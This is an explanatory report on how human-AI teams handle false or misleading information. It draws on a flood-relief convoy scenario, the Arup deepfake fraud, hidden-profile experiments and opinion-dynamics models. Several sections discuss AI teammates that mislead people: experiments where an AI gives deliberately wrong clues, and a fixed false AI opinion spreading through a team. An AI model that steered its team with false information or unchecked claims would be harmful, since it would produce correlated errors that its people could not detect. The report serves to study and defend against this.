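# Team decisions under false or misleading information in human-AI teams

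## Teams, information threats and what is known about them

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one AI system with distinct, interdependent roles and a common goal. Like any other team, it bases its decisions on the information it receives, some of which will be wrong, out of date, one-sided or planted. Two largely separate bodies of research are relevant. Human factors researchers study how people take in and act on information while running complex equipment. Social and cognitive psychologists study how people respond to false claims, mostly claims in the news. Both groups have run few experiments on whole teams facing false information, so the evidence in this section comes mainly from individuals, with some from all-human teams and some from simulation.

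The example from here on is a small team that has to get a relief convoy to a town cut off by floods, in a district where an armed group would like to stop the convoy. One analyst studies drone photographs, and the other handles radio traffic and messages from local people. An AI system uses reports from road and bridge sensors to map the open routes and recommend one. A commander then chooses between a shorter route north over a bridge and a longer one south through the hills. At three in the morning, the sensor on the north bridge freezes and starts repeating its last reading. The river washes away a span of the bridge at four, but at six the map still shows the bridge as open.

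### What makes this group a team

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, which a committee wrote with military uses in mind, follows the team researchers Salas, Bowers and Cannon-Bowers in defining a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. Interdependence is mainly what distinguishes a team from other arrangements. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but these are tools. People who each report separately to a superior officer and get separate orders back are not a team either. If the two analysts each sent the commander a note and never spoke, they would just be two of the commander's sources. This matters when a report is false, because the photo analyst may already have a picture of the broken span without knowing that anyone is relying on the bridge.

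The committee counts an AI system as a team member only if it is capable of interdependence and some autonomy. Autonomy always means autonomy from someone to do something in particular. The system in the example would be a *teammate* if it noticed that a bridge reading had not changed for three hours, asked the photo analyst for a new picture and redrew the map based on the answer. It would be an *adviser* if it only produced the map and the recommendation, which people could accept or reject. In a *human-in-the-loop system*, a person must supply, approve or be able to change a decision before it takes effect. The term describes who has authority over the decision but not how the work is divided, so it can apply to a teammate or an adviser. It also covers one person with an approve button, which is not really a team.

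The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose objection the committee discusses, doubts that designers can build systems that live up to the word "teammate". He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear who is in control. The committee conceded that the AI systems of its day fell well short of a good teammate, but it kept the word because the criteria for a good teammate give designers a goal. It denied that the word implies equal authority. Shneiderman's objection is reasonable where false information is concerned, because a commander who thinks of the map as a colleague's work may assume that a colleague would have mentioned an out-of-date reading.

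Authority alone does not give the commander control either. Boardman and Butcher, writing for a NATO working group, list five conditions for meaningful human control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. With the frozen sensor, the commander is still free to choose and has time to do so, but no longer understands the situation well enough.

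### Information threats and cognitive security

An information threat is information presented in a way that can harm judgement or behaviour, whether by accident or by design. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, a review that joins the two bodies of research, list three kinds:

- **Misinformation** is false information, whatever the intent. The frozen sensor produces misinformation.
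- **Disinformation** is false information that someone spreads on purpose. The armed group might forge a radio message from the bridge warden to say that the bridge is open.
- **Malinformation** is true information that someone uses to do harm. The group might send round a genuine, correctly dated photograph of a truck that burned on the south road two years ago, so as to push the convoy towards the bridge.

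Under these definitions, disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive, and the team usually cannot see the sender's intent. An attack can look like a software glitch or routine maintenance. The photograph is even harder to detect as a threat because it is genuine, so fact-checking won't expose it. It misleads by changing how much the commander fears one road. Allred and colleagues call malinformation understudied.

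*Cognitive security* is the usual name for defending people against these threats. *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches* describes an early research project on such attacks, in which an attacker need not control a system, only the conclusions its users draw. Definitions of cognitive security differ because people want to protect different things. A research lab at West Point, the US military academy, uses the term to mean keeping decisions rational under adversarial conditions. A policy brief from the EU's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) is concerned with influence campaigns that wear down public trust in democratic institutions. Some computer scientists use the term for cybersecurity methods modelled on human thought. Ask and colleagues extend it to "trusted boundaries" around any cognitive asset, human or not, while *Defining Comprehensive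 Cognitive Security in the Digital Era* defines it as both a state and a process in which malign influence cannot alter human cognition.

Definitions that require an adversary exclude the frozen sensor, while the broadest definitions include it but give an evaluator nothing to measure. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026), from the same group as the review, try to fix this in a later paper, *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*. They define cognitive security as the degree to which people use true and constructive information, in preference to other information, to reach judgements and decisions that fit the truth. The word "constructive" excludes truths told in order to mislead. They propose measuring cognitive security by whether people can tell true from false, what they do in the task, and what information they pass on. Their example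 of the second measure is where a pilot flies the aircraft after hearing a false heading over the radio.

This is the most useful definition for teams because the three behaviours can occur separately. The radio analyst, for example, may doubt the forged message but still relay it. In one study cited in the 2025 review, people deliberately shared 16% of the headlines they had identified as false. The definition explicitly applies only where true information is available. If the frozen sensor were the only source on the bridge, believing it would reflect a shortage of sensors rather than the team's judgement.

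### What members know and whom they follow

A *mental model* is a person's organised knowledge of how something works, which lets them predict what it will do. A *shared mental model* is the knowledge of the task, equipment and teammates that team members have in common. For example, if both analysts know that the AI system keeps a bridge marked open until a sensor reports otherwise, either of them can work out that a dead sensor would leave the bridge marked open on the map even if it had closed.

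*Situation awareness* is a person's understanding of what is happening at a particular time, such as the morning in the example. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into perception of the elements of a situation, comprehension of what they mean, and projection of what will happen next. In the example, the commander perceives an open bridge, comprehends that the northern route is usable, and projects an arrival by noon. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion is wrong because the bridge is broken. *Team situation awareness* is the team's joint grasp of the same three things. Each member needs the information relevant to their own role, but not everything the team knows. If only the photo analyst has seen the photograph of the broken span, the commander can't take it into account.

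Endsley (2018), in *Combating Information Attacks in the Age of the Internet*, applied this way of thinking to misinformation. She traced people's disagreement over basic facts to several causes, among them poorly presented information, deliberate attacks, spread through social networks, poor judgement of how reliable a source is, and a bias against whatever conflicts with existing beliefs. According to the 2025 review, she argued that information attacks undermine situation awareness, distort mental models and overload attention, and that part of the remedy is to design systems that support accurate perception, comprehension and projection. She was writing about the public reading online about the economy, climate change or vaccines. Extending her argument to a team with a map and a deadline is plausible, but it is an analogy, and Allred and colleagues found that little further work had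 followed. Interest has grown recently. Tossell, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Charting New Frontiers in Cognitive Security*, a conference panel that included Endsley, called the subject a growing frontier for human factors.

*Trust* is a member's willingness to depend on a source. *Reliance* is the member's actual use of that source. The commander may distrust the map but follow it because there is no time to do anything else, so a later section treats the measurement of trust separately. Trust is well *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the source is, both overall and case by case. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking the evidence oneself. The radio analyst shows this bias by accepting the green marking on the map when they could call the village beside the bridge to check.

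Automation bias is worse in a team than the case of a single person suggests, because several people may follow the same cue. A group tends to judge better than its individual members when their errors are independent and partly cancel. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) argues that one flawed or deceptive AI system can remove that independence and produce *correlated errors*, where several people are wrong for the same reason. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) makes much the same argument and adds that the risk grows when mental demands are high.

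The standard model of how teams work, the *input-mediator-output-input model* (Ilgen and colleagues, 2005), includes both trust and communication. Inputs are what the team starts with, such as training, size, structure and the difficulty of the task. Mediators turn inputs into results, and they include things members do, such as sharing information, and states that develop among them, such as trust. Outputs include the accuracy of the decision and effects on the team itself, such as cohesion. The second "input" stands for feedback from one task to the next. If the commander picks the south road that morning to save the bridge for heavier trucks, the convoy arrives, nobody finds out about the sensor, and the next day the team trusts the map as much as before.

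Researchers have applied the model to all-human, human-AI and human-robot teams, but it covers team effectiveness in general and does not trace how a piece of information affects a decision. Teams that share more information usually perform better. Allred and colleagues reasonably infer that when some of the information is false, performance will depend much more on the quality of what members share than on how readily they share it.

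### Habits of judgement that teams inherit

People in a team tend to believe incoming information, a habit known as *truth bias*. Experiments on individuals have found that this bias persists whatever their mental workload. People also tend to ignore available contextual clues about whether a message is true.

People rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, whether or not it is true. This is called the *illusory truth effect*. Further repetitions strengthen the effect by smaller and smaller amounts. The experiments in *Illusory implications* suggest that even incidental exposure to a false statement can lead people to believe it.

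In their 2026 paper Allred and colleagues derive the repetition effect from truth bias, using Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. A version with only two possibilities, true and false, shows how:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × *L*

Here *L* is how many times more likely the listener thinks they are to hear the claim if it is true than if it is false. For a listener with truth bias, *L* is above 1. If *L* is 2 and the listener starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, the odds rise to 2 to 1 after one hearing, 4 to 1 after two and 8 to 1 after three. As probabilities these are 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%, so each hearing adds less than the one before. The listener's mistake is to count each repeat as new evidence. If *L* is 1, repetition does not change the listener's belief. Their simulation used a six-point scale of truthfulness and came close to published data from individuals (R² = 0.86,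 where 1 is a perfect fit). This fit shows that truth bias could produce the effect, but it does not rule out other explanations, such as familiar statements being easier to recall. The mechanism is still a concern for a team that gets an hourly summary with "north bridge open" in it.

False information shapes people's judgement more when it comes from a source that seems credible, and credibility depends not only on accuracy but also on authority, shared group membership and a shared worldview. In the 2026 model, a source that the listener has dismissed has no effect, because its reports are treated as equally likely whether true or false. An attacker can therefore borrow a trusted name, like the bridge warden's, or try to discredit an honest source.

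Warnings and extra time to think reduce some of these effects in experiments, though falsehoods can still influence people's judgements after being corrected. Group discussion does not reliably help, since it can favour facts that everyone already has over those that only one member holds. Experience may not help either. Under time pressure, experienced firefighters and pilots rely on recognising patterns and consider few alternatives. Allred and colleagues leave open whether this shields them from false information or gives an attacker a pattern to imitate.

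### What researchers have measured

Most of what psychologists know about false information comes from asking individuals whether they believe short pieces of text. *What do we study when we study misinformation?* (Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 759 studies published between 2016 and mid-2022. Belief was an outcome in 78% of them. Fewer than 2% measured behaviour, and only one study measured any behaviour offline, which was how fast people tapped keys. When the material included text, it was usually one or two sentences long. Fewer than 7% of the studies left any delay between the false claim and the measurement. Hardly any of the studies tested conditions like those of a commander who acts on a map over several hours.

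Murphy and colleagues' count excluded studies whose false information had no meaning outside the experiment, which would rule out most simulated missions. It therefore covers research on public misinformation, and studies that planted errors in team exercises may exist outside it.

The lack of behavioural data also contributes to a dispute over how much harm misinformation does at scale. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that exposure is low and concentrated in a narrow fringe. Around the 2016 US election, untrustworthy sites made up 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites, and 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites. Ecker, Tay and colleagues reply in *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2025) that the amount is not negligible on a reasonably inclusive definition, and that misinformation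 does change important beliefs and behaviours. The dispute is therefore partly about what to count and partly about cause. Altay and Mercier accept in *Misinformation is a symptom* (2026) that false claims shape the form a mistaken belief takes, but they trace behaviour such as vaccine refusal to mistrust and polarisation. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues respond in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (2026) that the influence runs both ways. Two of that paper's authors also helped write an American Psychological Association consensus statement, *Using psychological science to understand and fight health misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2026), which lists the extent of the effect on real-world behaviour among the significant open questions.

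Little of this dispute applies to a small team. Low average exposure to false information matters little when a team has only one sensor reporting on a bridge, and a commander who sends trucks north because the map shows green has clearly acted on the report. It is still useful to ask what share of all reports is false, because most sensor reports are true and a team that learns to doubt everything will throw away good information along with the bad. Murphy and colleagues give the same warning about measures that make the public more sceptical of news in general.

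Allred and colleagues found in November 2025 that nobody had systematically studied how team dynamics alter the impact of information threats. In their March 2026 paper, they still presented their claims about teams as expectations and hypotheses. The few experiments so far are recent, and they include virtual-reality work on drone teams misled by their own AI system.

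## Tracing how false information enters a team and spreads

A false report does most of its damage after it enters a team, when people who never saw where it came from start planning around it. Anyone who runs a team therefore needs to know where such a report could enter and how discussion among members will affect it. The evidence about spread is better than the evidence about entry. It comes from experiments on all-human groups, a few experiments on groups that included an AI system, and a mathematical model. The evidence about entry is mostly single cases, so a procedure for mapping entry points has to rest on reasoning about how teams work rather than on trials.

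### Mapping the entry points

Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, describe a group of people and AI systems as a network whose nodes are the members and whose links can have directions. A network of this kind is also a convenient way to draw a map of entry points. The work starts at the decision and runs backwards:

1. Write down the decision and the few claims it depends on. For the relief convoy, the main claim is that trucks can cross the north bridge.
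2. Trace each claim back to the point where it entered the team, and note every person, system and channel on the way. "The bridge is open" leads from the commander to the map, from the map to the AI system, and from there to a single sensor.
3. At each stop, ask who sees the information first, who could check it without going back to the same source, and how many members depend on it.
4. Ask every member what they know about the claim that nobody has requested. Tracing backwards cannot find this information, because it never moved.

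For the convoy team, which has three people and one AI system, the result might look like this:

| Entry point | Example | Who sees it first | Who can check it | How many depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside source or sensor | The bridge sensor repeats an old reading | The AI system | The photo analyst, with a new picture; the radio analyst, with a call to the village | Four: the AI system and everyone who reads its map |
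| The AI's data or output | The AI system applies an outdated weight limit to the bridge | The commander, as part of a finished recommendation | Anyone who can open the inputs | Three: everyone who reads the map |
| A human member | The radio analyst mishears a village name and reports the wrong road as flooded | The radio analyst | Anyone who can replay the recording | Two: the commander, and the AI system if the analyst enters the report |
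| The channel between members and sources | Someone sends a radio message in the bridge warden's name | The radio analyst | The radio analyst, by calling the warden back | One at first, and more as people repeat it |
| Withheld information | A photograph of the broken span stays in the photo analyst's folder | The photo analyst | Nobody else, until they learn that it exists | Three, all of them working without it |

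The worrying rows are those where many members depend on information that its first recipient cannot check. The frozen sensor is the clearest example. The AI system gets the reading first but has no camera to check the bridge, while the two people who could check it see only a green line on a map. Printing the age of each reading beside the line would show them that the reading needed checking.

The map also shows when reports that seem separate have the same origin. If the radio analyst glances at the map and tells the commander that the north looks fine, the commander now has two reports that both come from one sensor. Tracing this doesn't require knowing whether anyone meant to deceive.

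A false message sent through a channel needs a different check from a false reading. The bridge warden may be honest and well informed, and the message may fit everything else the team knows, yet someone else wrote it. Studying the content more carefully won't help much in that case, so the analyst has to establish who wrote the message.

### The Arup video call

In January 2024 a clerk in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply from the Hong Kong Government to a legislator, says the email invited the clerk to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The clerk at first suspected phishing, as SC Media reported, but then joined the call and saw what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. Over about a week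 the clerk made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. The fraud came to light when the clerk spoke to head office.

The police told the broadcaster RTHK (2024) that the clerk was the only real person on the call and had paid because the others looked like the real people. The fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings, so the figures on the screen could not answer questions. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that four to six staff appeared on the call and that the fake finance chief spent most of it giving instructions, then left in a hurry. A police inspector told the paper that subordinates tend not to interrupt their superiors. The fraudsters sent further payment instructions by instant message.

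The clerk was misled mainly by the presence of colleagues who seemed to find the request normal. A secret payment order from one email address is suspicious, and a meeting looks like a way to verify it. Suppose each familiar face doubles the odds that the request is genuine. Five faces, counted as independent, would multiply the odds by 32. But one group of fraudsters controlled all five, so together they deserved no more weight than one face, and arguably no more than the original email.

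Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, told the World Economic Forum in *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that nobody had compromised the company's systems, and he called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering". On an entry-point map, the false information came through the channel, and the clerk, who saw it first, could check it only by leaving that channel. Police advised confirming details through regular channels and questioning the people on the screen. Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, adds that asking someone to turn their head can expose a fake.

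Calling head office on a number already in the directory will stay useful longer than asking a question, because it works however good the picture is. A question would probably have exposed a recording, but it might not expose a live imitation, and Greig made a rough live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software. The case is limited evidence because it is one fraud against an ordinary human workplace, in which AI was the attacker's tool and not a teammate. The clerk's reasoning is also known only through the police and the press.

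### Why groups leave out what only one member knows

The clerk trusted an agreement that did not exist. Real agreement can mislead a group too, even when every member is honest and every fact is true. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, explain how with a group of three that must choose between options A and B. There are seven facts in favour of A and four in favour of B, all equally convincing, so A is the better choice. The members hold them like this:

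| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 |

Each member knows three facts that favor A and four that favor B, so each arrives preferring B. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*, because members can see that A is better only by pooling what they know. Pooling should be easy, since each member has two facts for A that the others have never heard, while everyone already knows the facts for B.

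Stasser and Titus argue that discussion tends to go wrong for two reasons. A fact that several people know is more likely to come up, since any of them may remember it. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, partly because these come to mind more easily and partly because a discussion seems to call for arguing one's side. In this group both tendencies favour B.

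As a rough calculation, suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all three know comes up unless all of them fail to mention it, so the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A fact that only one person knows has a 30% chance of coming up. Member X must hear at least two new facts before A looks better than B, and the other two members know four such facts between them. The chance that X hears two or more is about 35%, before allowing for anyone's preference for B.

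Stasser and Titus had 228 university students meet in groups of four to choose a student body president from three imaginary candidates. The best candidate had eight good points, and each of the other two had four. In some groups, every student read the complete profiles. In the others, each student read only part of each profile and saw just two of the best candidate's good points, although the four students together had all eight. These groups tended to choose whichever candidate most of their members had favoured before the discussion. The students' recall afterwards indicated that discussion had mostly preserved their distorted impressions of the candidates.

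Later work on all-human groups supports the finding and narrows down the reason for it. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that every member already had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected decision quality. A meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, which Jarrett (2009) summarises, found that groups spend most of their time on what everyone already knows, and that groups that bring out unique information tend to decide better. Conflicting interests don't seem to explain this, because in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* most groups still picked the worse option when the experimenters gave all members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions.

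All the information in a hidden profile is true, so these experiments bear most directly on the last row of the map, withheld information. They also matter for the other rows because a false claim can be the information that everyone shares. In the convoy team, the AI system shows "north bridge open" to all three people, but only one of them has the photograph of the broken span. Based on the figures above, the false claim has a 66% chance of coming up in the discussion, compared with 30% for the photograph.

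### When an AI member knows everything, and when it knows only some of it

An AI system that held all the facts might solve this problem by reading them out. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues tested that idea in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members* (2025), with 215 students in 81 teams at universities in Mannheim, Darmstadt and Karlsruhe. Each team had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. Every member knew 16 of the 40 points, and the other 24 were spread among them. Members had ten minutes to memorise their own lists and up to half an hour to talk. The experimenters told them that each person held some unique information and that one candidate was the best.

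Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had all the facts. In the remaining teams, Alex replaced one of the three people and had only that person's list of facts. The members knew that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

| | Three people | Three people, AI with all the facts | Two people, AI with some of the facts |
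|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Chose the best candidate | 28.0% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Unshared facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Followed the AI's recommendation | n/a | 79% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.47 | 3.21 |

Guessing would have produced 25%, so teams of three people did hardly better than chance. Teams with an AI that had all the facts succeeded more than twice as often. An AI with only some of the facts made no difference to success, even though those teams brought up more unshared facts than the all-human teams and questioned Alex more than teams with the fully informed version did.

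When the AI, Alex, was only partly informed, it had the same slanted list that a person in its place would have had. It therefore recommended a wrong candidate, and most teams rightly rejected the recommendation. But they seem to have disregarded its facts as well as its advice. Even among the teams that got Alex to share everything on its list, only 23% chose correctly, compared with 82% where the list was complete. All eight teams that succeeded with a partly informed Alex included someone who had preferred the best candidate before the discussion.

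Zercher and colleagues attribute this to *social validation*, the tendency to believe a fact more readily when someone else can confirm it. When Alex had all the information, each of its facts matched one that a human member had memorised. When it had only part, some of its facts were new to all the human members, and the videos show teams reacting to these with surprise and then suspicion. This explanation fits the evidence, although the experiment did not vary social validation separately.

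There are other reasons for caution. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model might well ask people what they know before recommending anyone. The teams with a partly informed AI also had one fewer person, and the statistics could only partly adjust for this. More importantly for a team under threat, every fact that Alex held was true. When one AI holds all the facts, a single false one can reach everybody through it, and teams with such an AI followed its advice 79% of the time without knowing whether its information was complete. It would be safer for the system to list its facts, their sources and any known gaps before recommending anything.

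### Influence without trust

Teams in that experiment could reject Alex's advice, but an AI system can influence what people talk about even after they have decided that it is unreliable. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two experiments on this. In the first, 97 people answered five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which the researchers instructed to sound either warm or formal. Each person then spent about five minutes discussing the work face to face with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

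The researchers counted how many of the chatbot's words people used in the interview. As a baseline, they also counted matches with words that the other version had shown to someone else, because anyone discussing complaints will say "response" and "please". People used an average of 3.00 words per utterance from their own chatbot and 2.79 from the other one (p = 0.019). The difference is small, about one extra word every five utterances, but it appeared when people were talking to a different partner after they had finished using the chatbot. Before and after using the chatbot, people also answered a written question about how a team should handle complaints, and this showed no significant difference between the versions (p = 0.44). The experiment is therefore better evidence of a change in vocabulary than of a change in what people thought.

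In the other experiment, 69 people in 20 real teams spent 40 minutes on a video call working out the hidden rules of a treasure-chest puzzle. Every five to seven minutes, an AI "Puzzle Master" played a recorded clue in either a human or a robotic voice. Half of the teams got helpful clues, while the others got useless or wrong ones, such as a clue that a certain rule concerned the size of the gems when size was irrelevant.

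Riedl and colleagues measured how often a team used the AI's name for something, from 0 (never) to 1 (always), and compared the change after a clue with the change for things the clue had not mentioned. For the puzzle's central elements, use of the AI's names rose by 0.06 on average. It rose by 0.15 with helpful clues in a human voice and did not rise with bad clues in a robotic voice. Teams with bad clues did adopt the AI's words for minor elements, where the estimated rise was 0.11. People seem to have resisted the AI's language where they were paying attention and picked it up elsewhere.

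The effect on attention was more consistent. Right after a clue, teams talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned (regression estimate 0.35, p < 0.001), including teams that had bad clues and rated the AI as significantly less trustworthy. Overall, 77% of participants disagreed that the AI was part of their team. One team with bad clues had called the gems "diamonds" seven times in the first 15 minutes. Then the AI said "gems" in a misleading clue about something else, and the team said "gem" all eight times it mentioned them before the next clue. When a member later suggested that the clues were there to mislead them, another replied, "We have to trust the Puzzle Master." The team did not finish the puzzle.

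Calling a diamond a gem is harmless, but spending five of only 40 minutes on the wrong rule can do a lot of harm. Similarly, a convoy commander who rejects a false warning about the south road has still spent time considering that road instead of the bridge. The experiment did not establish how many wrong decisions this kind of distraction causes. It had just five teams in each condition, and the AI's title may have given the AI some authority. The paper also reports that the AI changed how much members' mental models agreed, but with those sample sizes the reported F of 5.5 would give a p of about 0.002, not 0.041, so that result is best set aside until someone corrects or repeats it. Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably have similar effects, but a team leader can read a sheet through beforehand and can hardly do the same with everything an AI system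 might say.

### How a false belief settles in a group

Mathematical models of opinion can follow a belief as it passes back and forth, which these experiments don't do, but the models make many simplifications. The *DeGroot model*, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, represents each person's opinion as a number. In every round, each person replaces their number with a weighted average of everyone's current numbers, including their own. The weight a person gives a teammate is that teammate's *influence weight*.

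People in the DeGroot model have no lasting memory of what they thought at the start. The *Friedkin-Johnsen model*, named after Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, adds one:

new opinion = *L* × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − *L*) × (starting opinion)

*L* is a person's openness to influence. At *L* = 0 they keep their initial opinion, and at *L* = 1 the model becomes DeGroot's.

Let 0 stand for the truth, that the north bridge is out, and 1 for the false belief that it is open. The three people in the convoy team all start at 0, perhaps because a villager has phoned. The AI system stays at 1 whatever anyone tells it. Each person gives the AI a weight of 0.2 and divides the other 0.8 among the three people. Since the people are all alike, they share a single opinion *x*, which changes in each round as follows:

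new *x* = *L* × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8*x*) + (1 − *L*) × 0

Opinions settle when the new *x* equals the old one. Solving *x* = 0.2*L* + 0.8*Lx* gives

*x* = 0.2*L* / (1 − 0.8*L*)

| Openness *L* | After one round | After three rounds | Settled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 1 |

An AI with a fifth of the influence thus determines the team's settled opinion entirely if people are completely open, and mostly if they are 90% open. In each round, people average in opinions that the AI has already shifted, while the AI never changes its own. Halving the AI's weight to 0.1 lowers the settled opinion from 0.64 to 0.47 at *L* = 0.9. At *L* = 1 the settled opinion is still 1, though the team takes longer to reach it. Lowering *L* from 0.9 to 0.5 while keeping the weight at 0.2 has a larger effect, reducing the settled opinion to 0.17.

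The calculation also shows that having teammates does not in itself protect people from a false claim. A person alone with the AI, who gave the 0.8 to their own current opinion, would reach the same final opinion, because teammates who have all heard the same false claim drift together. Members who differ can protect the team, however. Suppose the photo analyst has seen the broken span and will not change their opinion (*L* = 0), while the other two remain completely open and divide their 0.8 equally among the three people. Those two now settle at 0.43 instead of 1.

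The model can also show how a belief spreads to people who had no contact with its source. Suppose only the radio analyst listens to the AI, again with weight 0.2, and everyone has an *L* of 0.9 and weighs the three people equally. The radio analyst settles at 0.45, and the two who have never looked at the map settle at 0.34. Those two could truthfully say that their doubts about the villager's call came from a colleague.

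All of this is arithmetic on invented weights, and the model omits a good deal of what happens in a team:

- People exchange opinions but no reasons. In practice one photograph might end the argument, whereas in the model it counts only through the stubbornness of whoever holds it.
- Influence weights never change, however wrong the AI turns out to be. Trust can itself spread from one teammate to another, which is a separate process from the spread of beliefs.
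- Opinions can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, but a bridge is either passable or not. The model has no rule for turning opinions into a decision, so it can't show what happens when people who share a false cue take a vote.
- There is no deadline. At *L* = 1 the team's opinion is still only about 0.5 after three rounds, and a commander may have to decide by then.

The figures therefore do not predict results for any real team. The model is better at showing which changes matter. In it, a member who has independent evidence and sticks to it helps more than having everyone give the AI slightly less weight.

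### Sharing more, with a filter

The hidden-profile experiments suggest that teams should share more, while the opinion model shows a false belief growing as people share. These findings are compatible because people share different things in each case. Members of the groups that Winquist and Larson studied gained from hearing facts that were new to them. People in the model repeatedly hear only each other's conclusions and can't tell that these all come from one AI system. For example, "I have a picture of the north bridge from five o'clock" adds a fact to the discussion, but "I think the north is fine" may add nothing if the speaker got the idea from the map.

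Sharing more facts does not help if it brings in errors at the same rate. Suppose a team receives 20 reports, two of which are false. If members pass on a random half, their teammates get on average nine true reports and one false one. If members pass on everything, teammates get 18 true reports and two false ones. The proportion of false reports is the same, but if only one of them matters, it is now twice as likely to get through. If members instead check the reports first, and stop one false report along with two true ones by mistake, teammates get 16 true reports and one false one, which gives them nearly all the benefit of full sharing with half the errors.

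People can filter out false information better than they usually do. Allred and colleagues cite an experiment in which people shared less false information after being made aware of their own accuracy judgements. They also report that older adults share more false items on social media than younger adults do, despite being better at recognising them. These findings come from individuals handling public news, and a team on a mission may behave differently because the results affect its members.

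The choice of filter matters as much as having one. The obvious test is whether anyone else can confirm a report, and both the Arup clerk and the student teams with a partly informed Alex seem to have relied on something like it. The clerk accepted a false request because colleagues on screen appeared to support it, while the student teams discounted true facts because no colleague had heard them. This test favours whatever information is already widespread, which for the convoy team is the green line on the map.

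Asking where a report came from is a better test. The member passing it on can say who or what observed it, when, and whether they have checked it themselves. "Bridge open, from the map, sensor reading three hours old, not checked" takes a few seconds to say, and it lets the commander notice that a second report from the same map doesn't confirm the first. Members also don't have to choose between vouching for a doubtful report and withholding it. A photo analyst can send a picture and say that the dark patch in the river could be a missing span or a shadow, so the radio analyst knows to call the village.

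## Building shared mental models that survive false information

When a photo analyst sends the team a picture of a bridge that may be missing a span, they rely on the radio analyst to know what to do. The radio analyst has to know that there is a village beside the bridge, that someone there answers the phone, and that nobody else on the team will call. Shared knowledge like this saves a lot of talking, but when it is wrong, it misleads everyone at once. Most of the evidence on how it works comes from all-human teams, especially military and aviation crews. The evidence on teams with an AI member comes from some laboratory experiments, mostly on one person with one AI system, and a simulation.

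### What members share

The theory took its usual form in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, a 1993 chapter by the psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse. They proposed that members of an expert team hold four kinds of model in common, some of which go out of date faster than others:

| Model | What it covers | Stability | Example from the convoy team |
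|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | How the equipment works, its limits and likely failures | High | A bridge stays green on the map until a sensor reports otherwise |
| Task | Procedures, likely situations and ways of handling them | Medium | Heavy trucks can't use the hill road after rain |
| Team interaction | Who does what, and who gets information from whom | Medium | New drone pictures go to the photo analyst first |
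| Team | Teammates' knowledge, skills, preferences and habits | Low | The radio analyst holds back a rumour until a second villager confirms it |

These models let people coordinate without talking because each member can predict what the others need. Suppose a villager tells the radio analyst that the river has risen two metres. The radio analyst knows that high water threatens the bridge (task), that the map will not show the danger (equipment), and that the photo analyst can get a new picture (team interaction), so she passes on the news without being asked. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) argue that medical and military teams depend on this anticipation because their work is fast and closely linked. They contrast these teams with ones that mainly deliberate, such as software designers and consultants. The convoy team has to deliberate and also do fast, closely linked work.

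Knowledge learned in advance can't include new events, such as a bridge breaking this morning. The NASA psychologist Judith Orasanu used the term *shared situation model* for a crew's common understanding of the current problem, which the crew has to build by talking. She analysed what professional airline crews said during simulated in-flight emergencies. Captains of high-performing crews made more remarks that spelled out the problem, goals, plan or strategy, in both two- and three-person crews. In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas present a model of how existing knowledge turns into awareness of a changing situation.

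Silent coordination therefore has a drawback when information may be false. If everyone acts on "the bridge is open" without saying it aloud, the photo analyst never gets a reason to object.

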